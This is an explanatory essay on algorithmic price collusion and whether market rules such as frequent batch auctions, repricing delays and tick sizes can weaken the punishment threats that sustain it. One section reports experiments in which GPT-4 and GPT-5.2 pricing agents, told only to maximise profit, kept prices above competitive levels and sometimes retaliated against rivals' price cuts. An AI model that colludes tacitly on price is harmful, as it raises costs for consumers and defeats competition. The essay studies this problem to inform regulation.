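# Market Rules Against Algorithmic Collusion: Batch Auctions, Waiting Times, Random Matching, Anonymity and Limits on Price Information

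## How punishment keeps prices high, and what a market rule can change

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing software keeps competing firms' prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the firms. Such software is common. A survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that in 2015 more than a third of the vendors in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing. Algorithmic collusion is a form of tacit collusion, in which sellers or traders keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. Economists studied tacit collusion long before computers set prices. Competition law does little to prevent it, because the law mostly targets agreements.

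One possible response to algorithmic collusion is to change the rules of the market rather than the algorithms. An exchange can match orders in batches, a regulator can make sellers wait between price changes, and a platform can vary who competes with whom. Auctioneers can hide bidders' names, and authorities can limit what sellers see of each other's prices. Only some of these rules arose from concerns about algorithms. Whether any of them lowers prices depends on what keeps prices high, and the standard explanation in economics is the threat of punishment.

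### The repeated pricing game

Two sellers offer similar products. In every period, each posts a price without knowing what the other is about to post, and buyers then choose between them. If the market meets only once, a seller facing a high-priced rival does best to charge a little less and take some of the rival's customers. The rival reasons the same way, and the undercutting stops at the one-shot Nash price, where neither seller gains by changing its price alone. Most studies use this price as the competitive benchmark and call any price above it supra-competitive, whatever the cause.

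Both sellers would earn more if both charged more, but if they meet only once, nothing stops either from undercutting, because there is no later round in which the other could retaliate. When the same sellers meet repeatedly, a seller that departs from the high price (a deviation, normally an undercut that wins extra sales at once) can expect punishment, meaning that rivals afterwards set low prices that make the deviator worse off.

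Future profit usually counts for less than present profit. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. The discounted sum of the profits it can expect from the next period on is its continuation value. Collusion holds when

*one-period gain from undercutting ≤ discounted loss from punishment,*

where the loss is the difference between the continuation value of a seller that keeps to the high price and that of a seller under punishment. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) set out the formal version in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, following the economist Dilip Abreu's work on "simple penal codes". Their condition has to hold for every seller in every period, including the periods of punishment. Otherwise the sellers who are supposed to punish would rather not, and the threat would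 not be credible.

Suppose each seller earns 10 per period while both keep the price high. A seller that undercuts earns 15 for one period. From then on both charge the one-shot Nash price and earn 6 each, for ever. Keeping to the high price is worth 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 15 now plus 6δ/(1 − δ) later. Collusion therefore holds if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to 5 ≤ 4δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 5/9.

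The undercutter gains 5 once and loses 4 in every later period, so undercutting is unprofitable for a seller with δ above about 0.56. The threat is credible because neither seller can earn more by charging a different price while the other charges the one-shot Nash price. Game theorists call this plan, which James Friedman analysed in 1971, a grim trigger. Punishment does not have to last forever. In this example, two periods are enough if δ is at least about 0.72, but one period is never enough because the discounted loss is less than 4 and the gain is 5.

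### What slowing the market does

A rule that lengthens the time between price changes weakens the threat of punishment, because a firm that undercuts keeps its extra sales for longer before rivals can respond. With a yearly discount rate r and a period of Δ years, the discount factor is δ = e^(−rΔ). All three profits grow in proportion to the length of the period, so the threshold for δ stays at 5/9, and collusion fails only when Δ exceeds ln(9/5)/r. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is 0.588/0.10, or about 5.9 years.

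The reason for so large a number is that ordinary repricing intervals are tiny compared with the horizon over which firms discount. Measured in units of one period's profit, the undercutter's gain is always 5, while its loss from permanent punishment is:

| Time between price changes | δ at 10% a year | Discounted loss |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.9997 | about 14,600 |
| One month | 0.992 | about 478 |
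| One year | 0.905 | about 38 |
| 5.9 years | 0.556 | 5 |

When everyone sees everything, a rule that slows price changes from once a second to once a day, or even once a year, leaves the incentive to collude intact. Even if the punishment lasts only two periods, collusion survives unless each price stays fixed for at least about 3.2 years.

This calculation derives δ from the interest rate and the time between price changes. In a learning algorithm, the programmer sets δ as a number per step, regardless of how long a step lasts. Simulations usually use 0.95, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) record in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that corresponds to roughly six months between price changes, so a program that reprices every minute with δ at 0.95 discounts the future far more steeply than its owner does. If a rule lengthens the step from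 a minute to a day, δ stays at 0.95 until someone changes it. The rule does slow learning, because the algorithm gains experience one step at a time. Neither the theoretical result that delay hardly matters nor the intuition that delay lowers δ therefore carries over directly to software.

### Many possible outcomes, and noisy signals

The example has a single collusive price, but real sellers could settle on many. The folk theorem holds that sufficiently patient players who observe each other's actions can sustain almost any pattern of profits in equilibrium, provided each player earns more than the lowest profit its rivals could force on it. The possible prices include the monopoly price, the one-shot Nash price and nearly everything in between. Even a seller whose δ is too low for the monopoly price may sustain a smaller markup, since there is usually less to gain from undercutting it.

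Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that such a theorem establishes which outcomes can last but does not predict which one a given learning process will reach. This limits what theory can show about market rules. Collusion remains possible under almost any rule if the players are patient enough, so a rule's practical effect depends on which outcomes actual algorithms reach.

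The theory changes a good deal when monitoring is imperfect, meaning that sellers see only a noisy signal of each other's actions. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's classic 1984 model, producers choose how much to make and observe only the market price, which also moves with shifts in demand that none of them can see. A low price may mean that someone has secretly expanded output or that demand was weak. The producers restrain output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it falls below the trigger, they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed time and then return to restraint. Punishment can therefore start without any deviation, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and every price war results from weak demand. The producers still have to punish low prices, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

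In the earlier example, with δ at 0.95 and permanent punishment, being in the collusive phase is worth 80 more than being in the punishment phase if monitoring is perfect. If a bad signal turns up by chance in one period out of ten, the gap shrinks to about 28, because even sellers who never undercut expect a price war before long. An undercut also raises the probability of a bad signal only from 0.1 to q, rather than making punishment certain. The condition for collusion to hold becomes 5 ≤ 0.95 × (q − 0.1) × 27.6, so q must be at least 0.29, nearly three times the rate without an undercut. Patience can overcome almost any delay in punishment when monitoring is perfect, but it cannot make up for a signal that carries too little information. Even as δ approaches 1, q must still be at least 0.225.

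### The founding experiment

Theory does not settle whether software would find punishment strategies by itself. Earlier simulations had produced high prices, but some did so even with algorithms that had no memory of past play and so could not punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues were the first to clearly document the strategies behind the high prices.

They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which an algorithm updates an estimated long-run value for each action in each situation it meets. The estimates fill a table. After taking action *a* in situation *s*, earning profit π and arriving in situation *s′*, the algorithm replaces one cell:

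new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × the highest Q available in s′].

The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate. It was 0.15 in the main experiment. The algorithm usually picks the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes it picks one at random to explore.

The earlier example shows how such a table comes to reflect a threat. With δ at 0.95, permanent collusion is worth 200 and permanent punishment 120. Suppose an algorithm's table overrates undercutting at 200. The algorithm undercuts, earns 15, and then faces a price war worth 120. The new estimate is 0.85 × 200 + 0.15 × (15 + 0.95 × 120), or about 189. If this keeps happening, the estimate falls towards 129, and the algorithm stops undercutting without having been told that price wars exist.

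In the simulated market, two sellers with a marginal cost of 1 choose among 15 prices, from just below the one-shot Nash price of about 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of about 1.92. Each algorithm stores both prices from the previous period, which gives 225 possible situations and, with 15 prices to choose from in each, a table of 3,375 cells. The algorithms choose at random at first and explore less and less over time. A session ends when neither algorithm's preferred price in any situation has changed for 100,000 periods, and each combination of settings has 1,000 sessions. The algorithms are given no information about demand and no instruction to collude, and they cannot exchange messages.

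Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit gain index, which is profit above the Nash level divided by the difference between monopoly and Nash profit. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. It was 0.85 in the main case and between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. If we treat the 6 and 10 in the example as Nash and monopoly profit, an index of 0.85 means that each seller earns 9.4.

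In the study's best-known test, the researchers waited until the algorithms had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, to the level that maximised its immediate profit. In the next period the other algorithm cut its price too, and the first algorithm, now choosing its own price again, kept it low. Both prices then returned to their earlier level, in most cases within five to seven periods. Starting from a price of 1.78, for instance, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of how deep the forced cut had been. The undercut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

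This punishment is much milder than a grim trigger because algorithms that explore as they learn will sooner or later undercut by accident, and under a grim trigger one accident would end collusion for a very long time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes how prices recover in a similar experiment. Each agent matches the other's low price, then answers every matched pair of low prices with a slightly higher one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the original test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms and found that the rival's price fell in 1,013 of them, although they and others dispute that this is true punishment.

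Two checks support the view that the high prices depend on memory and on δ, the weight the algorithms give future profit. Algorithms without memory earned little more than Nash profit. When the researchers lowered δ, the profit gain index fell smoothly, to 0.16 at δ = 0.35. Below that it rose slightly, which they attribute to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning. The index began to fall well before δ reached about 0.40, the point below which a grim trigger could not sustain the monopoly price in that market. A market rule that weakens punishment might therefore lower prices well before it makes collusion impossible in theory.

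More sellers also helped buyers, up to a point. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

The experiment's main weakness as a guide to real markets is how slowly the algorithms learn. At the midpoint of the settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than a year and a half of repricing every minute, or over 2,300 years of repricing once a day. Firms can train software in simulation before they deploy it, but what an algorithm learns against one opponent transfers badly to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with opponents they had not trained against, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. Further learning reversed most of that drop in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that is still tens of thousands of periods.

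Q-learning with a table is also a primitive method. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, replaced the table with a neural network and let it respond to the direction of the rival's recent price changes. Prices settled about 12% above the one-shot Nash level. The sellers followed a rival's price cuts and increases, which looks more like human collusion.

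### Pricing agents built on language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid the problem of long training times because they are already trained and can follow instructions in ordinary words. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two sellers run by GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 periods. In each period the model received its cost, up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from earlier periods. Its instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit, and they never mentioned collusion or retaliation.

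Prices rose above the one-shot Nash level under both prompts in the main experiment. The first prompt only repeated the goal of profit, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The second added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more, and it led to lower prices. A rerun of the first prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 gave an average price of 1.79 and a profit gain index of about 0.43, so the effect has persisted across several generations of models.

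What keeps these prices up is harder to establish, because a language model has no table to inspect. Fish and colleagues rewound sessions to an earlier moment and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup over cost. They also estimated how each seller's price followed its rival's previous price. Under the first prompt, when a rival's price was lower by 1, the seller's price in the next period was lower by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.02 under the second prompt. They read both results as consistent with reward and punishment.

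The second result is weak evidence because, as Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, a seller that maximizes only this period's profit also lowers its price when a rival does. In this market, such a seller matches 29 to 44% of the cut. To separate punishment from this response, Tran and Yu copied running markets, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the rival's next price with its price in the original. Q-learning algorithms responded with cuts 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cut first lost money. Of nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, and most of the models that wrote about price wars never started one. GPT-5.2 matched a 10% cut in full, but the test did not settle whether undercutting it is profitable.

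Together, the two studies suggest that a language model can keep prices high to avoid a price war even when its rival would not fight one. A market rule that makes retaliation harder might not lower prices in that case.

Further training changes the picture, and the training partner matters a great deal. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding it for profit:

- Against copies of itself it learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one and ignored its rival.
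- Against a rival that always copied its last price, it learned to keep prices at about the monopoly level, but never to punish.
- Against a rival that kept undercutting, it learned to match the cuts. In four of nine training runs this was enough to make a 10% undercut unprofitable.

No run discovered the harsher price war that would have deterred the cheater, because the model hardly ever tried one.

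Discounting also works differently for language models, which have no discount factor δ that a programmer could set. Fish and colleagues instead told GPT-4, in one version of the prompt, that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The instruction barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 with it and 1.689 without it.

The number of sellers seems to matter more for language models than for Q-learning. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers run by a DeepSeek model reached sustained collusion after 195 rounds on average and four sellers after 542, while five did not reach it within 1,000 rounds. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they saw the raw history of rivals' prices, but priced more competitively when those prices were hidden and the history was condensed into a summary. In *Algorithmic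 Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied ready-trained pricing policies that meet for a limited time. They found that rational choices among such policies can end in collusion, for language models as for simpler algorithms, but saw no credible threats among the trained pairs they examined.

### The terms a rule can alter

The incentive condition has few parts, and a market rule can act on each of them. In the example with profits of 10, 15 and 6, changing one part at a time has these effects:

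| Term | Change | Lowest δ for collusion | Longest period at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original example | 0.56 | 5.9 years |
| Gain from undercutting | Undercutter earns 20 instead of 15 | 0.71 | 3.4 years |
| Speed of response | Rivals react one period later | 0.75 | 2.9 years |
| Monitoring | Rivals notice half of all undercuts | 0.71 | 3.4 years |
| Identity of the deviator | Undercutter faces punishment in one later period out of ten | 0.93 | 0.8 years |
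| Severity of punishment | Punished seller earns 9 instead of 6 | 0.83 | 1.8 years |

The fifth row represents a market where the undercutter mostly meets sellers who do not know that it undercut. The monitoring row assumes no false alarms, and noise of the kind Green and Porter studied would make collusion even harder.

A δ of 0.95 is above every threshold in the table. Taken literally, this means that none of these changes would stop patient sellers from colluding, and that a rule would have to change several terms at once or one of them drastically. But learning algorithms do not solve for equilibrium, and profits in the experiment fell smoothly as δ was lowered, which gives some reason to expect partial changes to have partial effects. The terms also interact. Hiding prices weakens monitoring, but it may also keep buyers from finding the cheaper seller, which would reduce the gain from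 undercutting and make collusion easier to sustain.

Any fall in prices has to be weighed against the rule's efficiency loss, meaning the gains from trade that buyers and sellers together lose because of the rule. A lower price on a trade that would have happened anyway only moves money from the seller to the buyer. If a buyer values a good at 12 and it costs 5 to make, a fall in price from 10 to 7 moves 3 to the buyer and leaves the total gain at 7. Efficiency improves when the lower price brings in a buyer who values the good at 9 and would not have bought at 10. It falls when a rule hinders a useful trade or forces a wasteful one. Suppose a waiting period holds the price at 7 while the cost of making the good jumps to 11. The buyer who values it at 9 still buys, and the trade reduces the total gain by 2. A rule can also reduce efficiency by delaying trades, matching buyers and sellers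 poorly or keeping buyers from comparing offers. These losses occur whether or not the sellers were colluding.

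## Frequent batch auctions on securities exchanges

Most stock exchanges match orders continuously, one at a time. A frequent batch auction collects orders for a short interval and clears them together at a single price. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed these auctions to end a race for speed among trading firms, not to prevent collusion. They matter for collusion because they change how soon a firm can respond when a rival undercuts it.

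### The continuous order book and the batch auction

On a continuous order book, traders either post an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or accept someone else's. The highest posted buying price is the bid, the lowest posted selling price is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Market makers are firms that post offers both to buy and to sell and earn the spread. The exchange's computer handles messages in order of arrival. An incoming order trades with the best-priced offer first and, among offers at the same price, with the oldest first.

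Under continuous trading, a firm can profit by reacting to news first. Suppose a market maker offers shares at 100.05 and news raises their value to 100.20. The market maker tries to withdraw its offer, while other firms send orders to buy at the old price, a practice known as sniping. If N equally fast firms react, one market maker and N − 1 snipers, a sniper's order arrives first with probability (N − 1)/N, as Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko explain in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (2021). With ten firms, that is 90%. Market makers recover the losses by widening their spreads, and every firm buys faster equipment to keep up with its rivals.

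A frequent batch auction works as follows:

1. During the interval, which might last a tenth of a second, traders send, change and withdraw sealed orders.
2. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up the shares that traders want to buy and sell at each price.
3. It sets one price where supply meets demand, and everyone who trades pays or receives that price. If too many orders compete at that price, each gets a proportional share of the trades, and arriving early in the interval brings no advantage.
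4. The exchange publishes the result and the next interval begins.

In an example from Indriawan and colleagues, buyers want 20 shares at up to 10.00 and another 50 at up to 9.99. Sellers offer 50 shares at 10.00 and 50 more at 10.01. The auction trades 20 shares at 10.00, and 30 shares remain for sale at that price.

Batching usually gives the market maker time to withdraw its outdated offer before the auction clears. If the market maker doesn't withdraw in time, the snipers have to bid against each other for its shares, which pushes the price towards 100.20.

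### What batching does to the incentive to undercut

Suppose two market makers, A and B, sell a share worth $100.00. A batch auction runs every tenth of a second, and in each one buyers want 100 shares and will pay up to $100.10 per share. Prices move in steps of one cent, and each market maker names one price at which it will sell up to 100 shares. If both ask $100.05, each sells 50 shares per batch and earns $2.50.

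Suppose A now asks 100.04. It sells all 100 shares and earns $4.00, which is $1.50 more than it would have earned by colluding, and B cannot respond until the batch has cleared. In the next batch both ask 100.01 and earn $0.50 each. A's profit in that batch is $2.00 less than under collusion, so one batch of punishment is enough to outweigh its gain. The threat is credible because 100.01 is a one-shot Nash price, since a seller that deviates from it would sell nothing at a higher price and make no profit at a lower one.

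On a continuous book, B might respond within a millisecond, by which time A has sold only one share at the lower price. Batching makes A's gain a hundred times larger, but it also makes each round of punishment a hundred times more costly:

| Trading rule | Time until B can respond | A's gain from undercutting | A's loss from one equally long spell of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous book | 1 millisecond | $0.015 | $0.02 |
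| Batch every tenth of a second | 0.1 seconds | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Batch every five seconds | 5 seconds | $75 | $100 |

A trading day of six and a half hours contains 234,000 batches of a tenth of a second, so B has many chances to retaliate. By the arithmetic of the previous section, patient firms could sustain collusion unless the batch interval lasted years.

The auction's pricing and sharing rules have opposite effects on the incentive to undercut. Suppose A offers only 99 shares at 100.04. The hundredth share has to come from B at 100.05, which becomes the price for everyone. A earns $4.95, so its gain from undercutting rises from $1.50 to $2.45, and it would take two batches of prices at 100.01 to cancel it. But the proportional sharing of trades removes a reason to undercut. On a continuous book, if A posted its offer at 100.05 before B did, B sells nothing until A runs out of shares,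 so B would gain the full $4.00 by asking 100.04. In a batch auction, B gets half the trades at 100.05 without lowering its price.

Sealed orders do little to prevent monitoring if the exchange publishes the results. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, which ran batch auctions every five seconds until 2020, reported the volume traded after each auction and the total size of the unfilled orders at five price levels on each side. Indriawan and colleagues note that this disclosure policy closely resembles the one Budish and colleagues recommend. In the example, B would see a price of 100.04 and know that it had asked for more. If there were several other market makers, B could not tell which of them had undercut it, but it would not need to, because a low price punishes them all. An exchange could publish less, but honest traders would then have less information about what a share is worth.

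Batching might reduce collusion mainly by bringing in competitors. A firm without the fastest equipment loses money to snipers on a continuous book but could survive in a batch auction. Calvano and colleagues found that profits fell as the number of sellers rose. How many firms would enter is an open question.

### Learning traders in simulated markets

No published experiment appears to compare how much learning algorithms collude in a frequent batch auction with how much they collude in a continuous order book. The likely effect of batching has to be inferred from the incentive condition and from simulations of markets that share some features with a batch auction.

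In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied a market based on a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. Although not designed as a batch auction, it similarly pools each period's orders and clears them together. Several speculators know what the asset is worth. They trade alongside noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to its value, and investors who respond to the price but not to information about value. A market maker sets the price, weighing the cost of holding inventory against the cost of pricing errors.

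A speculator who buys heavily on good news pushes the price up, which reduces the profit on every share that the speculators buy. Collusion in this market therefore means that each speculator buys less than it would if it considered only its own profit in that period, so the price moves less and all of them earn more. A speculator deviates by placing a larger order.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning algorithms that remembered only the previous period's price and asset value. The algorithms earned profits above the competitive level across a wide range of market conditions, but the reason differed between markets.

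When there was little noise trading and price efficiency was low (prices tracked the asset's expected value only loosely), the algorithms learned price triggers like those in Green and Porter's model, with a spell of aggressive trading as the punishment. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders can sustain such a scheme only under these conditions. The price has to reveal enough about the speculators' orders for them to monitor each other, but those orders must not move the price so much that the profit from private information disappears. These two requirements cannot both be met when noise trading or price efficiency is high.

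In those markets the algorithms did not learn price triggers, but their profits stayed above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues attribute this to over-pruning, a learning error in which an algorithm abandons a good strategy after bad luck. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a cautious one earns 8, but noise trading makes the results of the large order swing widely. An algorithm with a learning rate of 0.15 correctly values the large order at 10, then happens to lose 20 on it. Leaving future profits aside, its new estimate is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−20) = 5.5. The cautious order now looks better, so the algorithm switches to it and gathers no more evidence about the large one. If the large order had instead earned 40 by luck, the estimate would have risen to 14.5, and the algorithm would have kept placing large orders until later results brought the estimate back down. Only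 bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. When all the speculators drift towards cautious orders, they all earn more, even without any threat of punishment.

Less noise trading raises collusive profits from price triggers and lowers those from over-pruning. A higher discount factor δ also raises profits from price triggers but hardly affects those from over-pruning. This is a problem for any batch auction designed to make prices less revealing, because the auction might stop the algorithms from using price triggers but over-pruning could still keep their profits high.

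One limitation is that every speculator in these simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues think this uniformity helps collusion but is not essential to it.

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, tested directly for punishment in a market where two traders submit orders simultaneously and trade at the same price. Each trader is a neural network that has to sell 100 shares over ten rounds, starting from a price of 10. Every sale lowers the price, and part of the drop is permanent. If both sell ten shares per round, each receives 13 less than its shares were worth at the starting price. If both sell everything in the first round, the price drops to 9.60 and each loses 40. Both therefore do better if both sell gradually, but each is tempted to sell somewhat earlier than the other, before the other's sales lower the price.

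The traders see past prices and their own trades but not each other's. After training, all ten pairs sold more slowly and at lower cost than in the Nash equilibrium. The researchers then forced one trader to open with the first trade of a schedule that would have been profitable against a passive rival. The other trader responded by selling more in rounds two to five, which pushed the price down while the deviator still had shares to sell. In all 10,000 test cases, the deviator lost more from this response than it had gained, while the other trader's costs barely changed.

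The 10,000 cases come from only ten trained pairs whose test runs were nearly identical, so they are weaker evidence than 10,000 independent cases would be. The price also had almost no random movement, so each trader could work out its rival's sales from the price alone. Real prices are far noisier. Even so, the experiment is evidence that simultaneous orders at one price are not enough to prevent punishment.

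Electricity markets offer another comparison because many collect bids and clear them together. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) found cases in which learning bidders sustained supra-competitive outcomes. According to Koulouris and Campajola, when Seredyński and Tsaousoglou forced a bidder to deviate, some market configurations produced temporary punitive bids followed by a recovery.

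Learning algorithms can also reach wide spreads in markets without a public order book. Cont and Xiong (2023), in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, simulated dealers who answer clients' requests for quotes. A dealer became less likely to win a trade as its own quote worsened or its rivals' quotes improved. The dealers used neural networks and shared no information, yet their spreads settled significantly above the Nash level. A wide spread alone does not establish whether dealers punish each other, so it is unclear whether a rule that hindered punishment would narrow it.

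By contrast, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov describe competition without collusion among market-making algorithms in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025). But they trained these algorithms against an opponent with a fixed strategy, so the two sides could not learn to cooperate. They also rewarded one algorithm for reducing its opponent's profit, and that algorithm unsurprisingly narrowed spreads.

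Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, prove a stronger result for algorithms with no internal regret. In the long run, such an algorithm could not have earned noticeably more by replacing every instance of one quote with another quote. Under a technical condition, the average behaviour of these algorithms approaches competitive pricing as the minimum price step shrinks. However, trading firms choose their own algorithms, and a batch auction does not require them to use this kind. Onger and Foscari also show that in standard cases the competitive spread is proportional to the volatility of the asset's value, so a regulator could mistake a wider spread caused by higher volatility for collusion.

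Some evidence suggests that an auction's pricing rule affects how algorithms bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that Q-learning bidders bid less in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, than in second-price auctions, where it pays the runner-up's. A batch auction is like a second-price auction in that most traders' own orders do not determine the price they pay, which is a mild point in its favour. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cautions that the finding rests entirely on Q-learning, whereas the main bidding systems on large auction platforms are built to spread a fixed budget across many auctions.

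### Tick size

Another exchange rule, the tick size, which is the smallest step by which prices can differ, has been tested more directly. Its link with collusion predates learning algorithms. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that market makers were avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads at a quarter of a dollar or more. The finding helped move the United States to decimal prices.

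In the example of A and B, the tick matters even without punishment. Suppose both ask *k* ticks above the share's value. Each sells half of the shares, so it earns *k*/2 ticks for every share that buyers want. A seller that undercuts by one tick makes all the sales and earns *k* − 1 ticks per share. That is more than *k*/2 only if *k* is greater than 2, so prices one and two ticks above value are both one-shot Nash prices. A and B can therefore hold the price up to two ticks above value without any threat. That is a fifth of a cent with a tick of a tenth of a cent, two cents with a tick of one cent, and ten cents (the most above value that buyers will pay) with a tick of five cents.

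Cartea, Chang and Penalva, in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, also found multiple Nash prices in a richer model, where the best offer does not always trade first because messages take varying times to reach the exchange. Their algorithms saw only their own actions and noisy profits, and often settled on one of the more profitable Nash prices. As the tick shrinks, the range of Nash prices narrows toward the competitive price, so a regulator can limit the excess profit by choosing a small tick. But the algorithms then take longer to settle, which may itself be costly.

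This limit does not hold for every algorithm. Q-learning without memory often produced offers above the most profitable Nash price. Typically, one market maker earned less than the other and did not take better options available to it.

A smaller tick does not remove the threat of punishment either. If A and B collude at 100.05 and the tick is a tenth of a cent, A can undercut at 100.049 and gain $2.40, compared with $1.50 under the larger tick. But if both then ask 100.001, A loses $2.45 in the next batch, still slightly more than it gained.

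### Speed races, delay and Taiwan's switch

The main argument for batch auctions is that they end the speed race. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) reports measurements from the London Stock Exchange showing that races to reach outdated quotes are frequent, last microseconds and account for a substantial share of trading volume. The equipment that firms buy to win these races does nothing for other investors, who pay for it through wider spreads. In laboratory experiments by Aldrich and López Vargas, batch auctions led to lower transaction costs than continuous trading.

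The main drawback is delay. A trader who arrives at a random moment waits half an interval on average, which is 0.05 seconds if auctions run every 0.1 seconds and 2.5 seconds if they run every 5 seconds. Between auctions, no trade can reveal how news has changed the value of a share. According to Aldridge's survey, prices go stale if the interval is long, while a very short interval brings back some of the sniping.

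Researchers disagree about how much the delay matters. Aldridge (2026), in *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, models three kinds of trading venue and ranks batch auctions last for total welfare, behind continuous exchanges and behind dark pools, which hide orders until they trade. In a simulation, welfare was 52% higher on the continuous exchange than in the batch auction. Part of the loss comes from traders who stay away because their orders may not be filled. The rest comes from waiting, and equals the average cost of waiting per unit of time, multiplied by half the interval and by the number of traders. The simulated interval was long enough for about five traders to arrive. Because the cost of waiting is proportional to the interval, cutting five seconds to a tenth of a second would remove 98% of that cost, so the 52% figure is weak evidence about very short batches in heavily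 traded shares.

Taiwan provides the best field evidence. Between 2010 and 2014, its stock exchange shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to five. This improved overall market quality, though results for price efficiency were mixed. On 23 March 2020, the exchange replaced the auctions with continuous trading.

Indriawan and colleagues examined the 100 largest Taiwanese stocks from November 2019 to July 2020 and used Korean stocks for comparison, because the switch coincided with the start of the pandemic. They split the cost of trading, measured by the effective spread, into adverse selection and the realized spread. Suppose a buyer pays 10.02 when the midpoint between bid and ask is 10.00. The effective spread is twice the difference, or 4 cents. If the midpoint is 10.015 fifteen seconds later, 3 of those cents are adverse selection, the market maker's loss from selling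 just before the price rose. The remaining cent is the realized spread, which covers the market maker's other costs and its profit.

After the switch to continuous trading, adverse selection rose substantially and the realized spread fell by less, so trading became more expensive. The increase in trading costs was concentrated in the most heavily traded stocks. In the least traded third of the sample, the two changes cancelled out. The rise in adverse selection is what Budish and colleagues' theory of sniping predicts.

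The realized spread is more relevant to collusion because it includes market makers' profits. If batch auctions had made collusion harder in Taiwan, those profits should have risen when the auctions ended. The realized spread fell instead, which doesn't support the idea that five-second auctions had held down market makers' margins. This is weak evidence, because the measure also includes the costs of holding inventory and running the business, and nobody has established whether Taiwanese market makers were colluding.

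Other studies of the same switch are more favourable to continuous trading. Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026), as summarized in Aldridge's survey, found that liquidity and price efficiency improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, but that efficiency improved only marginally for large ones. Faster traders captured more of the benefit, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. Citadel Securities, a large market maker with a commercial interest in the outcome, compared Taiwan with Hong Kong in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) and reported lower spreads, more liquidity and higher volume after the switch.

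The findings on spreads may conflict partly because of how spreads were measured. A batch auction has no continuous bid and ask, so Indriawan and colleagues had to infer a spread from the orders left unfilled after each auction. The results for small companies are easier to reconcile with theirs, because sniping matters less and delay matters more when trading is thin.

The Taiwan Monthly, the exchange's own publication, reported that orders rose by nearly 50% after the switch and that trading value and the number of shares traded rose by more than 80%. Trading surged around the world during the pandemic, so the new system can't have caused all of this increase. But Indriawan and colleagues found an increase relative to Korea, and they suspect that sniping drove much of it. Exchanges earn fees on volume, so they have little reason to adopt batch auctions even if investors would benefit. In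 the United States, the exchange operator Cboe got approval in 2021 to run periodic auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but only alongside continuous trading.

### Periodic auctions in Europe

Several European venues also run periodic auctions alongside continuous markets. These auctions grew after European rules capped dark pool trading, and their growth prompted a review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. In 2019 ESMA found that 99.9% of the orders in periodic auctions were pegged to prices set elsewhere, and that about 80% traded at the midpoint of the spread on the continuous market, as Aldridge reports.

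Such auctions provide little evidence on whether batching makes market makers compete harder on price. A trader whose order follows the midpoint is not undercutting anyone, and its price depends on quotes from the continuous market. If market makers there kept both the bid and the ask artificially high, the midpoint would also be too high. If they widened the spread evenly on both sides, traders in the periodic auction would avoid the extra cost, but only if they found a counterparty at the midpoint.

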